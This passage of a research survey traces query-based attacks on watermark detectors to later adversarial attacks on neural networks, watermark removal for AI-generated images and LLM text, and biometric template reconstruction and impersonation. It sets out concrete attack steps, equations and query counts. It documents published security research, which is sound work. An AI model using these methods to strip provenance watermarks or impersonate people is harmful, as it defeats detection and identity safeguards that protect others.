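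The blind attack also mostly changed the frequencies that carried the watermark. The BOWS algorithm divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG does, and describes each block by the strengths of 64 wave patterns, or frequencies. It hides the watermark in 12 of them. When Comesaña and Pérez-González removed their attack's changes to the other 52, the PSNR rose by only 0.8 to 1.8 dB. So between two thirds and four fifths of the attack's energy was already in the 12 watermarked frequencies, which make up less than a fifth of the total.

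Earl (2007), in *Tangential sensitivity analysis of watermarks using prior information*, used far fewer queries. His method follows the boundary instead of estimating which way it faces, so the boundary doesn't have to be nearly flat. The method concentrates on changes the eye is unlikely to notice. With slightly more than 1,500 queries, he scored about 38, 35 and 36 dB. His scores were rising so fast at the end of the first stage that he might have won if the contest had lasted a few hours longer, according to the winner, Craver (2007), in *Estimation of Information Hiding Algorithms and Parameters*.

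### Superrobustness

Craver, Atakli and Yu, who won the first stage, used the detector to identify the algorithm before they tried to remove the watermark. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007) describes how they tried to damage the pictures as badly as possible while keeping the watermark detectable. In one test they shifted the brightness of every 8 × 8 block by the largest possible amount. The PSNR fell to about 4 dB and the picture was ruined, but the detector still found the watermark. Most watermarks would not survive this, but one stored in the variations within each block would be unaffected. Further tests narrowed the location down to the correct 12 frequencies.

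The watermark survives certain kinds of damage far beyond what anyone would reasonably expect, a property they call superrobustness. This has little use, since nobody needs a watermark in a ruined picture, and it shows an attacker how the detector works.

The team then amplified the largest frequency coefficients until the detector no longer found the watermark, and restored them one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the detector still found nothing. In the first image, multiplying four of the 49,152 coefficients by 3.55 was enough to remove the watermark, with a PSNR of 39.67 dB. The average PSNR over the three images was 39.22 dB, and the work took thousands of queries made by hand. Despite the high PSNR, the changes left a few obvious blotches. Craver attributes the weakness to the decoder, which extracts a long message from the image and compares it with a stored one. A few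 large spikes in the right places could disrupt the decoding.

Craver and colleagues also used superrobustness to automatically estimate the threshold of detectors that use normalised correlation, the cosine between an image and the secret pattern. Such a detector accepts every image within a certain angle of the pattern, so the accepted images form a cone. The attacker repeatedly adds random noise, keeping each addition only if the detector still answers yes. In high dimensions, the growing noise soon reaches the surface of the cone and stays there. The cosine of the angle between the results of two separate runs is the square of the detector's threshold. For a test detector with a threshold of 0.5, two runs took an average of 1,016 queries and gave estimates close to the true value. The attacker can then calculate the false alarm rate from the threshold and the number of features. For the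 test detector, it was about 2.4 × 10⁻³³, far too small to measure by waiting for false alarms.

Deep networks have a similar flaw. In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues showed that they could change what a picture depicts without changing a network's response to it.

### Towards 60 decibels

Westfeld began his sensitivity attack on 24 March 2006, nine days after the first stage ended, but his first attempt failed. Starting from an image near the boundary, he raised and lowered each of 4,096 frequency coefficients by 20. For a correlation detector, at most one of these two changes can remove the watermark. But both changes removed it for 308 coefficients, and neither did for 2,802. He suspected that the decoder was, in effect, randomising the boundary.

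He then looked for a few coefficients that would remove the watermark on their own if he changed them a lot. Three were enough in the first image, which gave 42.6 dB. To test another coefficient, he added it to the set and reduced the change to every member to keep the total distortion the same. If the detector still found no watermark, he kept the new coefficient. After about 2,500 calls he had 30 such coefficients and could reduce the changes enough to reach 49.0 dB. After about 100,000 calls per image he had between 185 and 424 coefficients, and no pixel differed from the marked image by more than four grey levels.

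| Attack on the BOWS images | Calls to the detector | PSNR in dB |
|---|---|---|
| Earl | Slightly over 1,500 | About 38, 35 and 36 |
| Craver and colleagues | Thousands, by hand | 39.2 on average |
| Blind Newton, 4,096 components | About 82,000 per image (estimate) | Over 40 |
| Westfeld | About 100,000 per image | 60.7, 57.1 and 57.3 |
| Blind Newton, all components | Over 5 million per image (estimate) | 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 |

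The removal could be undone even when the attacked image had a high PSNR. A reviewer of Comesaña and Pérez-González's paper copied the attacked images from the PDF and ran them through the detector, which found the watermark again. The two researchers reproduced this for the first and third images. They suspected that shrinking the images to fit the page had smoothed them, which would weaken the attack's changes more than the watermark. To check, they applied a Wiener filter, a standard noise-removal tool, and the detector found the watermark in all three images.

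The attack was fragile because it stopped as soon as it crossed the boundary, so losing a little of the change was enough to undo it. Some adversarial examples against neural networks are fragile in the same way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in 2016 that after adversarial images were printed and photographed, the subtle ones made over many steps stopped fooling the classifier more often than the cruder ones made in a single step. An attacker can guard against this by going further past the boundary, as Biggio and colleagues do.

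### The same methods against neural networks

Brendel and colleagues described their Boundary Attack as the first effective decision-based attack on deep networks that could handle large natural images. Their review of earlier decision-based attacks covers linear and other simple classifiers but does not mention watermarking.

The attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and moves towards the original image. Each round takes a random step sideways, at a constant distance from the original, and then a small step towards it. The attacker keeps the result only if the network still gets it wrong. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps pass this test, the attacker makes them smaller. Craver's growing noise uses the same keep-or-discard rule but moves away from the original image.

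The Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but it needed an average of 1.2 million calls per image on ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. It needed far fewer calls to find changes that were barely visible. The attack also worked on two of Clarifai's commercial services, one for recognising brands and one for recognising celebrities, though it often left slightly visible noise.

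Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by estimating a gradient. Their attack finds the boundary by bisection and tests B small random changes u₁, …, u_B from there. It then calculates

(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where x is the image on the boundary, δ is a small number, and φ is +1 if the network gets the altered image wrong and −1 if it gets it right. This is the averaging of random patterns described above for watermarks. The attack then steps in the estimated direction, halving the step until the network gets the result wrong, and bisects back towards the original. The first round uses 100 random changes, and later rounds use more.

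Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNet-50 and reported the median distance between the original and altered images. Converted to PSNR, so that they can stand beside the BOWS results, the figures are:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.4 dB | 32.0 dB |
| 5,000 | 21.7 dB | 44.5 dB |
| 20,000 | 43.1 dB | 53.3 dB |

These figures are for attacks that accept any wrong answer. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong answer out of a thousand, HopSkipJump reached only 31.0 dB after 20,000 queries. A watermark detector has only two possible answers, so this difficulty doesn't arise when attacking one.

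Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, recognised the resemblance to watermarking. Teddy Furon had worked on watermark security for years, including the theory of leaking keys with Cayre and Fontaine. In their view, the watermarking literature since 1997 already contained all the ingredients of current decision-based attacks, and HopSkipJump is very similar to the Blind Newton attack. Set side by side, the steps largely bear this out:

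| Attack | Reaching the boundary | Choosing a direction | Choosing the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Newton (2006) | Bisection | Gradient, from one small change per pixel | Shrink by 0.7 until the distortion falls |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | Random walk along the boundary | Random | Aim for about half of sideways steps to succeed |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Bisection | Gradient, from random changes to all pixels | Halve until the answer is wrong |
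| SurFree (2020) | Bisection | Random, tried both ways | Bisection over an angle |

Blind Newton and HopSkipJump differ mainly in how they estimate the gradient. Blind Newton measures the effect of one pixel at a time, using a bisection of perhaps 20 queries, while each HopSkipJump query tests a change to all the pixels at once. If the boundary is flat and all pixels matter equally, the cosine between the estimate and the shortest path is about 3.6 times as large for HopSkipJump as for Blind Newton with the same number of queries. On a plain correlation detector, the single-pixel tests of Cox and Linnartz would do slightly better than HopSkipJump, because each takes one query and gives a definite sign. But they only work on an image so close to the boundary that changing one pixel can change the answer, and they assume that each pixel has the same effect everywhere, which is not true of a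 deep network.

SurFree doesn't use a gradient. It takes the original image, the current image on the boundary and a random direction, which together define a plane. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on the line nearest the original lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current one. The attack tries a few points on both sides of the circle. When the network misclassifies one, the attack bisects along the circle to find the boundary. If the best point is at an angle ψ from the current image, as seen from the original, the distance from the original shrinks from d to d · cos ψ.

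Maho and colleagues credit Earl with an optional refinement for curved boundaries, and like him they adapt the changes to the picture's content so that busy areas hide them. They also restrict the changes to half of the frequencies in each 8 × 8 block. Together these measures cut the average distance after 1,000 queries from 17.2 to 10.2, a gain of about 4.5 dB. Within 2,000 queries, SurFree brought half of the test images to a PSNR of 37.8 dB or better, compared with 13% for HopSkipJump. A rival attack, QEBA, overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries.

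Earl's result of 35 to 38 dB from about 1,500 queries is in the same range, but it comes from three watermarked photographs and is not directly comparable with results from an image-recognition test set.

The two fields are less alike in what a successful attack gains. Someone who recovers W can strip it from every file that carries it, whereas a decision-based attack on a network yields one altered image, and the attacker generally has to start again for the next. The Blind Newton attack is closer to the network attacks, since it looks for the smallest change to one image and does not try to recover the key. Quiring and Rieck also point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking* that a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data, while a watermark designer has more freedom to choose the boundary's shape.

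### Public detectors for AI-generated content

Researchers have since reduced the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same estimated distance from the original. If only one of the altered images fools the network, that direction is better, and the attacker avoids the extra queries needed to measure either distance exactly. On six image classifiers, it outperformed four leading decision-based attacks.

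Watermarking of AI-generated images has led researchers to use these methods against watermark detectors again, the kind of target for which Cox and Linnartz devised the original method. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes an attack called WEvade, which Jiang, Zhang and Gong presented in 2023. When attackers can see only whether the detector finds a mark, WEvade relies on a surrogate detector and on carefully chosen queries. The query version builds on HopSkipJump.

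Attackers can also query the system that adds the watermark. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* (2025) presents attacks on models that mark every picture they output. The attacks use a model's responses to learn how it adds the mark, then reverse the process. The paper concludes that operators need to detect such use of their services.

For text from language models, a yes-or-no detector may be less dangerous. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) finds that such answers only help an attacker know when to stop editing. A detector that reports a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, reveals far more. The attacker can remove one word and estimate that word's share of the score from the change in the p-value.

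The sensitivity attack suggests that yes-or-no answers could reveal more than when to stop editing. An attacker could edit a text until its score is just above the threshold and then replace one word at a time, as Cox and Linnartz did with pixels. This would be harder than with images, because a word can't change by a small amount, and in many schemes replacing one word also changes the scores of the words that follow it.

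## Impersonation and face reconstruction from biometric match scores

Around 2000, companies that sold face and fingerprint recognition told customers that nobody could turn a stored template back into a picture. Adler lists four reasons they gave: a template records features, such as the points where fingerprint ridges end or split, rather than the image itself; it draws on only a small part of the image; it takes up a few hundred bytes, far less than a picture; and its format is a trade secret. If the vendors were right, a template was about as harmless as the scrambled form in which computers store passwords, and organisations could handle templates much more freely than photographs. The argument also helped reassure people worried about having their fingerprints or faces stored on identity cards.

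The small size offers less protection than it seems to. Adler and colleagues later estimated that the features used in face recognition carry only 37 to 45 bits of information about who a person is, which would fit in six bytes. In any case, all four reasons concern the template's contents, and an attacker who can use the matcher doesn't need to read the template.

Unlike a password check, which reveals only whether a guess is right, a biometric match score also reveals how close a wrong guess came. An attacker can start with any image, make a small change, keep the change if the score goes up, and repeat. Soutar and colleagues proposed this hill-climbing attack in 1999. American City & County's *Biometric Standards Pave The Way For Greater Implementation* describes Colin Soutar as chief technology officer of the biometrics company Bioscrypt and a work group chairman in the BioAPI consortium.

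An attacker may want to be accepted as someone, or to find out what that person looks like. Adler (2007), in *Biometric System Security*, separates these aims and considers how many attempts each would take by brute force. With a large and varied collection of faces, an impostor needs about 1/FMR attempts, where FMR is the false match rate, so a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 attempts. Finding the person's exact picture by trial and error is hopeless, since the number of possible grey images of 150 × 200 pixels has more than 72,000 digits. Access to match scores shortens both searches, but two images that score as similar may not look alike to a person.

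### Adler's attack on face recognition

In 2003 Adler built a working attack on a face recognition server. The attacker knew only which record belonged to the target and could ask the server for the match score between that record and any image.

Changing random pixels doesn't work, so Adler changed the image by adding eigenfaces. These are patterns calculated from a collection of face photographs. Adding different amounts of them to the average face gives a good approximation to most other faces:

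face ≈ μ + c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c_k e_k

where μ is the average face, e₁ to e_k are the eigenfaces and c₁ to c_k are the amounts. Adler used 300 eigenfaces, so the attacker had to find 300 numbers instead of 30,000 pixels, and every image tried along the way looked more or less like a face. The attack has four steps:

1. Collect face photographs, scale them to 150 × 200 pixels with the eyes in the same place, and calculate the eigenfaces.
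2. Compare each photograph with the target's record, and start from the one with the highest score.
3. Add a small amount of one eigenface to the image. Try six different amounts and keep the one that scores best.
4. Do the same with the next eigenface, and carry on until the score stops rising.

The score levelled off after about 2,500 rounds, or 15,000 comparisons, by which time the attack had gone through all the eigenfaces eight times. In a typical run, the score rose from 0.72, which indicated very different people, to 0.94, a very probable match. To show what the attack could do, Adler started from a face that looked unlike the target. The attack mainly changed the eyebrows, nose and mouth. It left the hair, ears and width of the face almost as they were, probably because the template did not record them. Averaging the results from four starting faces gave a picture with the target's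 main features but obvious flaws.

Adler later reported tests on three commercial products, in which every regenerated image matched its target with over 99.9% confidence. He acknowledged in the same slides that the images did not look much like the originals, so the attack was much better at impersonation than at face reconstruction.

Encrypting the templates does not stop Adler's attack, because the attacker needs only the scores that the matcher returns after decrypting a template and making the comparison. In 2001 Hill worked out the structure of one vendor's fingerprint templates and used it to generate images that the matcher accepted, but that attack required reading the template, so encryption would have prevented it. Adler points out that an agency with permission to check its own records against another agency's list of wanted people could use the scores to reconstruct the faces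 of the people on the list.

### Rounding the scores

Soutar and colleagues also suggested reporting the score only in coarse steps as a defence. Most small changes to an image then leave the reported score unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether they help. The Open Group's *CDSA/CSSM Authentication* (2000), a technical standard based on the first version of BioAPI, adopted the idea and said that it "eliminates this method of attack". It did not specify how coarse the steps had to be, because that depends on the type of biometric and the matching method.

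In 2004 Adler got around the rounding by deliberately making part of the image worse. Suppose the matcher rounds scores down to whole numbers, and the attacker's current image scores 7.6. A change to the top left quarter raises the true score to 7.65, but the matcher still reports 7. The attacker now adds noise to the opposite quarter, at the bottom right, until the true score falls to 6.98 and the matcher reports 6. With the noise in place, the same change raises the true score to 7.03, and the matcher reports 7 again. The attacker keeps the change, removes the noise and moves on to another quarter.

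The trick requires the score to be roughly a sum of contributions from different parts of the face. If a change to one eye helped only while noise covered the mouth, the improvement would vanish when the attacker removed the noise. Adler attributes the attack's success to this additivity.

Adler tested the modified attack on a commercial face recognition program, using five target images and three sizes of rounding step. Each run took 3,000 rounds and 135,000 comparisons, which a PC of the time completed in 122 minutes. Adler converted the scores into a confidence, the estimated probability that two images with a given score show the same person. In a representative case, the confidence rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with practically no rounding, to 0.997 with a step of 0.5 and to 0.978 with a step of 1.0.

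The image would still have failed against a system with a false match rate of 1%, even though the last figure seems close to certainty. The coarsest rounding therefore protected against impersonation, at least for the 3,000 rounds and 100 eigenfaces that Adler used. Adler expected the attack to do better with more rounds and more eigenfaces. But legitimate users of the scores lose the same information as the attacker, since a step of that size can change the confidence by up to 10.6%.

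Rounding match scores doesn't change how the matcher compares faces. It only hides the small changes in score that the attacker was following. Adler got around this by working near the points where the rounded score moves from one value to the next, because small changes to the image still show up there. Some later defences for neural networks similarly hide a model's gradients without moving its decision boundary.

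Cox and Linnartz had already attacked watermark detectors in this way in the late 1990s. They degraded an image until it lay on the decision boundary, then tested its pixels. A rounded score is equivalent to a series of yes-or-no detectors with different thresholds, and the noise brings the image to the nearest threshold. Adler cites no work on watermarking, so this looks like an independent discovery.

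The modified attack also worked on a system that was not meant to produce a match score. Biometric encryption combines a secret code with a person's biometric data so that only a fresh image of the same person can release the code. In *Vulnerabilities in Biometric Encryption Systems*, Adler (2005) attacked a simplified version of a scheme by Soutar and colleagues, adapted from fingerprints to faces. The scheme stored each of 20 secret bits in five places, and Adler used the agreement among the copies as a match score. The score could take only a limited number of values, so the attack needed the noise trick.

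The attack soon reached a perfect score of 1.0 with images that did not closely resemble the enrolled face. Other photographs of the real person typically scored only 0.82 to 0.86. Bioscrypt said it had improved the scheme considerably since publishing it, and Adler presented the attack as a general method, not necessarily a break of any product.

### Comparing hill climbing with brute force

If an impostor can get in by trying enough faces or fingerprints, hill climbing is useful for impersonation only if it takes fewer attempts or resources. Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006) made this comparison for fingerprints in *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, attacking 150 accounts on each of two systems. One was NFIS2, a software package from the US standards institute NIST. The other was a prototype smart card that stored its owner's template and did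 the matching on the chip, then returned a score from 0 to 100 to the connected computer.

Both systems compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, so the attack could submit lists of invented minutiae directly to the matcher without producing a fingerprint image. It started with the best of 100 random lists, then moved, added, replaced or deleted one minutia at a time and kept any change that raised the score. The attacker had to know the template format and be able to bypass the fingerprint sensor.

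Martinez-Diaz and colleagues counted the attack as successful only if it needed fewer attempts than brute force would need on average. NFIS2 had a false match rate of 0.1%, so the limit was 1,000 attempts. The first version broke only two of the 150 accounts. Placing the minutiae only where real fingerprints usually have them raised this to seven. Adding and replacing minutiae raised the score most often, and an attack using only those two changes broke 40 accounts. On the smart card, the best version broke 123 accounts within 640 attempts. It started with 25 minutiae per list, although the average real fingerprint in the test had 38.

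If every brute-force attempt has the same independent chance of success, about 63% of accounts would be broken within the average number of attempts needed. That would be about 95 of the 150, more than hill climbing broke on NFIS2 but fewer than it broke on the card. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues also concluded that hill climbing may be less effective than brute force on NFIS2, but they warned against relying on this comparison alone, because efficient brute force requires over a thousand real fingerprint templates and hill climbing requires none. With a limit of 5,000 attempts instead of 1,000, the same hill-climbing attack broke 143 accounts on NFIS2.

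Hill climbing did better against a face matcher. In *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System*, Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues attacked 200 accounts on a system that described each face by 91 numbers. Their attack starts with a statistical distribution estimated from the faces of 70 other people. In each round, it draws 25 sets of numbers from the distribution, compares them with the target's record and picks the five with the highest scores. It then shifts the distribution towards those five, giving them and the old distribution equal weight.

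| False match rate | Accounts broken | Average comparisons, hill climbing | Average comparisons, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 840 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 98.5% | 1,068 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 86% | 4,492 | 10,000 |

The hill-climbing averages cover only the accounts that the attack broke, so they make the attack look a little faster than it was. At the strictest setting, 28 accounts survived. Galbally and colleagues compared each of these with four other photographs of its owner, and the system rejected every photograph, so the attack had broken every account that its owner could have used.

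One control experiment shows how much the scores contributed. With the weight on new evidence set to zero, the attack kept drawing from the original distribution regardless of the scores, and broke no accounts in 25,000 comparisons per account. *On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* (2010) extends the attack to a matcher that compares parts of the face separately, and reports that it broke over 85% of the accounts on both systems.

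### Solving for the template

Hill climbing chooses each query based on earlier scores, but an attacker can also recover a template from queries fixed in advance. Mohanty, Sarkar and Kasturi showed this in 2007. They collected the scores for a set of known faces and used them to set up and solve equations for the unknown template. A second calculation turned the template back into a face. Galbally and colleagues object that the method needs many real face images to begin with.

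*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, by Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, uses the same principle against modern systems. Suppose the target's template f is a list of d numbers, and the system reports the squared distance s between f and any list q that the attacker submits. Each query gives an equation:

|f|² − 2 f·q + |q|² = s

The attacker knows q and s. The term |f|² is unknown but the same every time, so subtracting one equation from another removes it:

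2 f·(q₁ − q₂) = |q₁|² − |q₂|² − s₁ + s₂

This leaves a linear equation in the d unknown numbers in f. With d + 1 queries, the attacker gets d such equations and can solve for f. If the system reports the cosine between two vectors of length 1, each score is f·q, and d queries are enough.

The template plays the same role here as a watermark detector's secret pattern, but it is much shorter. The pattern in the worked example had 262,144 entries, while ArcFace and FaceNet, two widely used face recognition networks, reduce a face to 512 numbers.

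In the tests, 513 queries were enough to recover templates almost exactly from a system that reported squared distances. After 4,000 queries, hill climbing's estimates were still about 0.33 away from the templates. That was close enough for impersonation, because the ArcFace system accepted distances up to 1.18 at a false match rate of 0.1%. A more accurate template is more useful to an attacker who wants to reconstruct the face.

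These systems protected their templates with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it. This removes a weakness that Adler pointed out in ordinary encryption, where the matcher must decrypt a template before using it. But an attacker who learns the score still has the same equations to solve.

### Model inversion and score-based attacks on networks

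In machine learning, reconstructing private data from a model's outputs is called model inversion. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart brought it to wide attention in 2015 with an attack that recovered recognisable faces from a classifier. The classifier was trained to identify a fixed group of people, and for each image it returned a confidence for every name. The attacker picked a name and adjusted an image to raise the confidence for that name. This is hill climbing with a confidence instead of a match score. However, the information about a face is spread through the classifier's trained weights, while a biometric system stores each person's template as a separate record and can enrol someone new without retraining.

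Fredrikson and colleagues also found that rounding the confidences to the nearest 0.05 prevented their attack from producing a recognisable face. They tested this defence only against their existing attack, not against one designed to get around it. Eleven years earlier, Adler had built an attack designed to get around the rounding of face match scores.

Score-based attacks that produce adversarial examples developed along similar lines. ZOO, presented by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues in 2017, estimates how a network's score changes when the attacker nudges one pixel value up and then down:

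slope ≈ (score with the nudge up − score with the nudge down) / (2 × size of the nudge)

A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating every slope once would take more than half a million queries. ZOO changes a small random selection of values at a time, and can begin with a coarse version of the change that has far fewer values. Adler's eigenfaces also reduced the number of directions to search. Unlike ZOO, which must keep the image close to the original, a hill-climbing attacker can accept any image that matches.

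Eigenfaces remain useful against deep networks. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, present an attack called DarkerBB that reconstructs faces in colour from similarity scores alone. It describes a face by the amounts c of 1,024 eigenfaces. In each step it picks a random list of changes u, with standard deviation σ, and makes two queries, one with u added to c and one with u subtracted. From the two scores it estimates an uphill direction:

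G = k · (S(c + u) − S(c − u)) / (2σ) · u

where S is the similarity score and k = 1,024 is the number of eigenfaces. The attack then moves c a little way along G. Adler tried several amounts of one eigenface and kept the best, while DarkerBB adjusts all of them together.

Some starting runs do much better than others, so DarkerBB starts with ten short runs of 500 steps, chooses the one with the highest score and continues it for another 15,000 steps. The total is about 20,000 steps per face, with two queries per step.

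Razzhigaev and colleagues tested their reconstructions on pairs of photographs from standard collections. They replaced one photograph in each same-person pair with a reconstruction, then measured how accurately a network could tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, ArcFace was 99.78% accurate with reconstructions made by querying ArcFace, compared with 99.83% with real photographs. FaceNet, which the attack had not queried, was 92.23% accurate with the same reconstructions, compared with 99.18% with real photographs. FaceNet's accuracy fell further, from 95.74% to 83.23%, on a collection that pairs frontal views with profiles.

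The attack's results were therefore partly specific to ArcFace. Longer runs also suggest this. ArcFace's similarity score kept rising up to 45,000 steps, but FaceNet's levelled off at around 20,000 to 25,000 steps and sometimes fell after that. Further steps raised the ArcFace score without making the image more like the person, much as happened with Adler's perfect match in 2005. Razzhigaev and colleagues stopped at 20,000 steps for this reason.

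### Recovering a template from yes-or-no answers

In 2007 Adler recommended preventing reconstruction from scores by limiting which images people can submit or by returning only a match or non-match decision. Newer systems with homomorphic encryption take the second approach and return only an encrypted yes or no. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* shows that the template can still leak.

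The system accepts every list of numbers within a certain distance T of the template, so the accepted lists fill a ball with the template at its centre. The attacker finds the centre from points on the surface:

1. Submit the features of many different faces until the system accepts one. On average this takes 1/FMR attempts.
2. From the accepted point, go a distance of 2T in a random direction, which is always far enough to leave the ball. Use bisection to find where the answer changes.
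3. Repeat step 2 in other random directions until there are d + 1 points on the surface.
4. Solve for the point that is equally far from all of them.

Take a template with only two numbers, (1, 2), and a system that accepts anything within a distance of 5. Suppose three bisections end at the points (6, 2), (1, 7) and (−2, 6). The attacker doesn't know the template (a, b), but knows that its distance from all three points is the same. For the first two points, this means

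(6 − a)² + (2 − b)² = (1 − a)² + (7 − b)²

The squares of a and b cancel, leaving b = a + 1. The first and third points give b = 2a in the same way. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 2, which is the template. The calculation does not use the distance of 5, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of it to know how far to go in step 2.

If each bisection takes P queries, the expected total is

1/FMR + P(d + 1)

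Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman used P = 20 for templates of 512 numbers, so the bisections take 20 × 513 = 10,260 queries. Finding the first accepted face adds about 100 queries if the false match rate is 1%, or about 1,000 if it is 0.1%, which brings the total to about 10,360 or 11,260. Reducing the false match rate tenfold therefore increases the number of queries by less than 9%.

The squared distance between the recovered templates and the originals was less than 0.00007. For comparison, the researchers averaged the features of all the strangers' faces that the system wrongly accepted, which left an error of 0.3 or more with the same number of queries. Real faces are not evenly spread around the template, so their average is off-centre however many the attacker collects. The averaging attacks on watermark detectors avoid this problem because the attacker chooses the random patterns.

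The researchers turned templates into pictures with an existing program that searches a face generator's output for an image with the right features. At least 99% of the pictures passed the original matcher when it compared them with the enrolled photograph. In the hardest test, a different network compared each picture with a different photograph of the same person, and between 33.6% and 80% passed, depending on the networks and the threshold.

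Watermark researchers had been recovering secrets from the shape of the boundary between a detector's yes and no answers since the 1990s. The main geometrical difference is that a correlation detector's boundary is flat, which reveals the direction of the secret pattern, while a biometric matcher's boundary curves around the template and so reveals its exact position. A leaked face template is also harder to replace than a leaked watermark, because people can't choose a new face as a film studio can choose a new watermark for its next film. Some systems distort each image with a replaceable key before making the template, so that the operator can cancel a stolen template. Adler warns that anyone who obtains the key could probably undo the distortion.

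Adler's face attack needed only images, but the yes-or-no attack requires the attacker to submit chosen lists of numbers directly to the matcher, for instance by taking control of the sensor. Someone who can only hold a photograph up to a camera can't carry it out, because there is no easy way to make a face with exactly the required features. The attack also needs more than 10,000 attempts on one account, and Adler's needed even more, so locking the account after a few failures would stop both.

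## Fake fingerprints and samples that match many people

An attacker who can't feed data directly into a fingerprint matcher can still put a fake finger on its sensor. Even with only five tries per account, an attacker can break into many accounts by finding a fingerprint that matches many people.

### Copying a finger

Matsumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, made fake fingers from gelatine, which is cheap and easy to buy. They made the moulds either by pressing a live finger into them or by processing an image of a print left on glass, which doesn't need the owner's cooperation. Eleven fingerprint devices with optical or capacitive sensors accepted the gummy fingers at "extremely high rates". Patents had already described checks for a live finger, but manufacturers usually didn't say whether their products included any.

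A gummy finger copies the enrolled person's ridges, so a more accurate matcher would accept a good copy just as readily. The attack exploits the assumption that the ridges belong to a living finger, not a mistake in the matcher. Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues, in *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack*, contrast such copies with inputs computed from scratch by analysing weaknesses in the matching algorithm. These inputs can be made without anything from the victim and may not resemble anyone. Of the two kinds of attack, only the computed inputs are closely related to adversarial examples.

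Researchers are still working on detecting copies. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tests its detector on data from LivDet, a series of competitions in telling live fingers from fakes. The materials in the 2019 data still include gelatine, along with latex and wood glue. In the 2021 data, the test fakes include materials missing from the training data, so a detector can't succeed just by recognizing the materials it was trained on. Some of the 2021 fakes were made with the owner's cooperation and others from prints left on a screen, much like Matsumoto's two methods.

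### Computing a pattern that survives a printer

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed patterns for eyeglass frames that made face recognition networks misidentify the wearer. They had full knowledge of the networks. When they could alter every pixel of a face in a digital image, the attack always worked, with an average change of 1.7 grey levels. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, over 13 times the change made by the attack.

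They therefore confined the changes to the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and allowed much larger changes there. To impersonate a person t, the attacker solves

minimise Σ loss(x + r, t) + 0.15 · TV(r) + 0.25 · NPS(r)

where r is the pattern and the loss is low when the network identifies the wearer as t. The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the attacker in slightly different poses, so that the same pattern works for all of them. In each round of the optimisation, the program also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the face.

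The other two terms deal with the camera and the printer. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives a smooth pattern, which looks more natural and is easier for a camera to capture accurately. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together the distances from a pixel's colour to each of 30 printable colours, then adds up the results for all pixels. If a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a light grey of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and pure white would score 0. Sharif and colleagues also measured how the printer distorted each colour, then sent it the colour that would print closest to the one they wanted.

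Here the attacker, like the owner in watermarking, has to design a pattern that survives printing and scanning. The attacker does this by including the expected distortions in the optimisation.

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents each, and stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows. All three avoided recognition in at least 80% of their photographs, although one needed larger frames to fool one of the two networks. Impersonation was less reliable. Of six randomly assigned impersonations, two worked in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in only about 16%. When the network had to reach a minimum confidence, the first two still worked every time, the middle two worked in 75% and 48% of photographs, and the last two never worked.

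Checks for a live face can largely stop earlier attacks that impersonated people with masks or downloaded photographs, but they may not stop someone wearing the eyeglass frames, because the frames sit on a live face. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) later reported more robust and less conspicuous frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*.

### Wolves

Each pair of frames suits one wearer and, for impersonation, one target. Speaker recognition researchers had long noticed that some people's ordinary voices cause far more errors than others. *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) described four types of speaker, named after animals. Systems work normally for sheep and often fail to recognise goats. Lambs are easy to imitate, so systems are unusually likely to mistake other people for them. Wolves have voices that are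 unusually likely to pass for someone else's.

Doddington and colleagues looked for these animals in results from a system at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, using telephone speech from women and 399,462 comparisons between different speakers. Statistical tests rejected the idea that all speakers were equally likely to pass for others. But they thought that wolves were probably the extreme end of a continuum rather than a separate group, and that differences between telephones might explain part of the effect. They also warned that someone could find wolves and recruit them to defeat a system.

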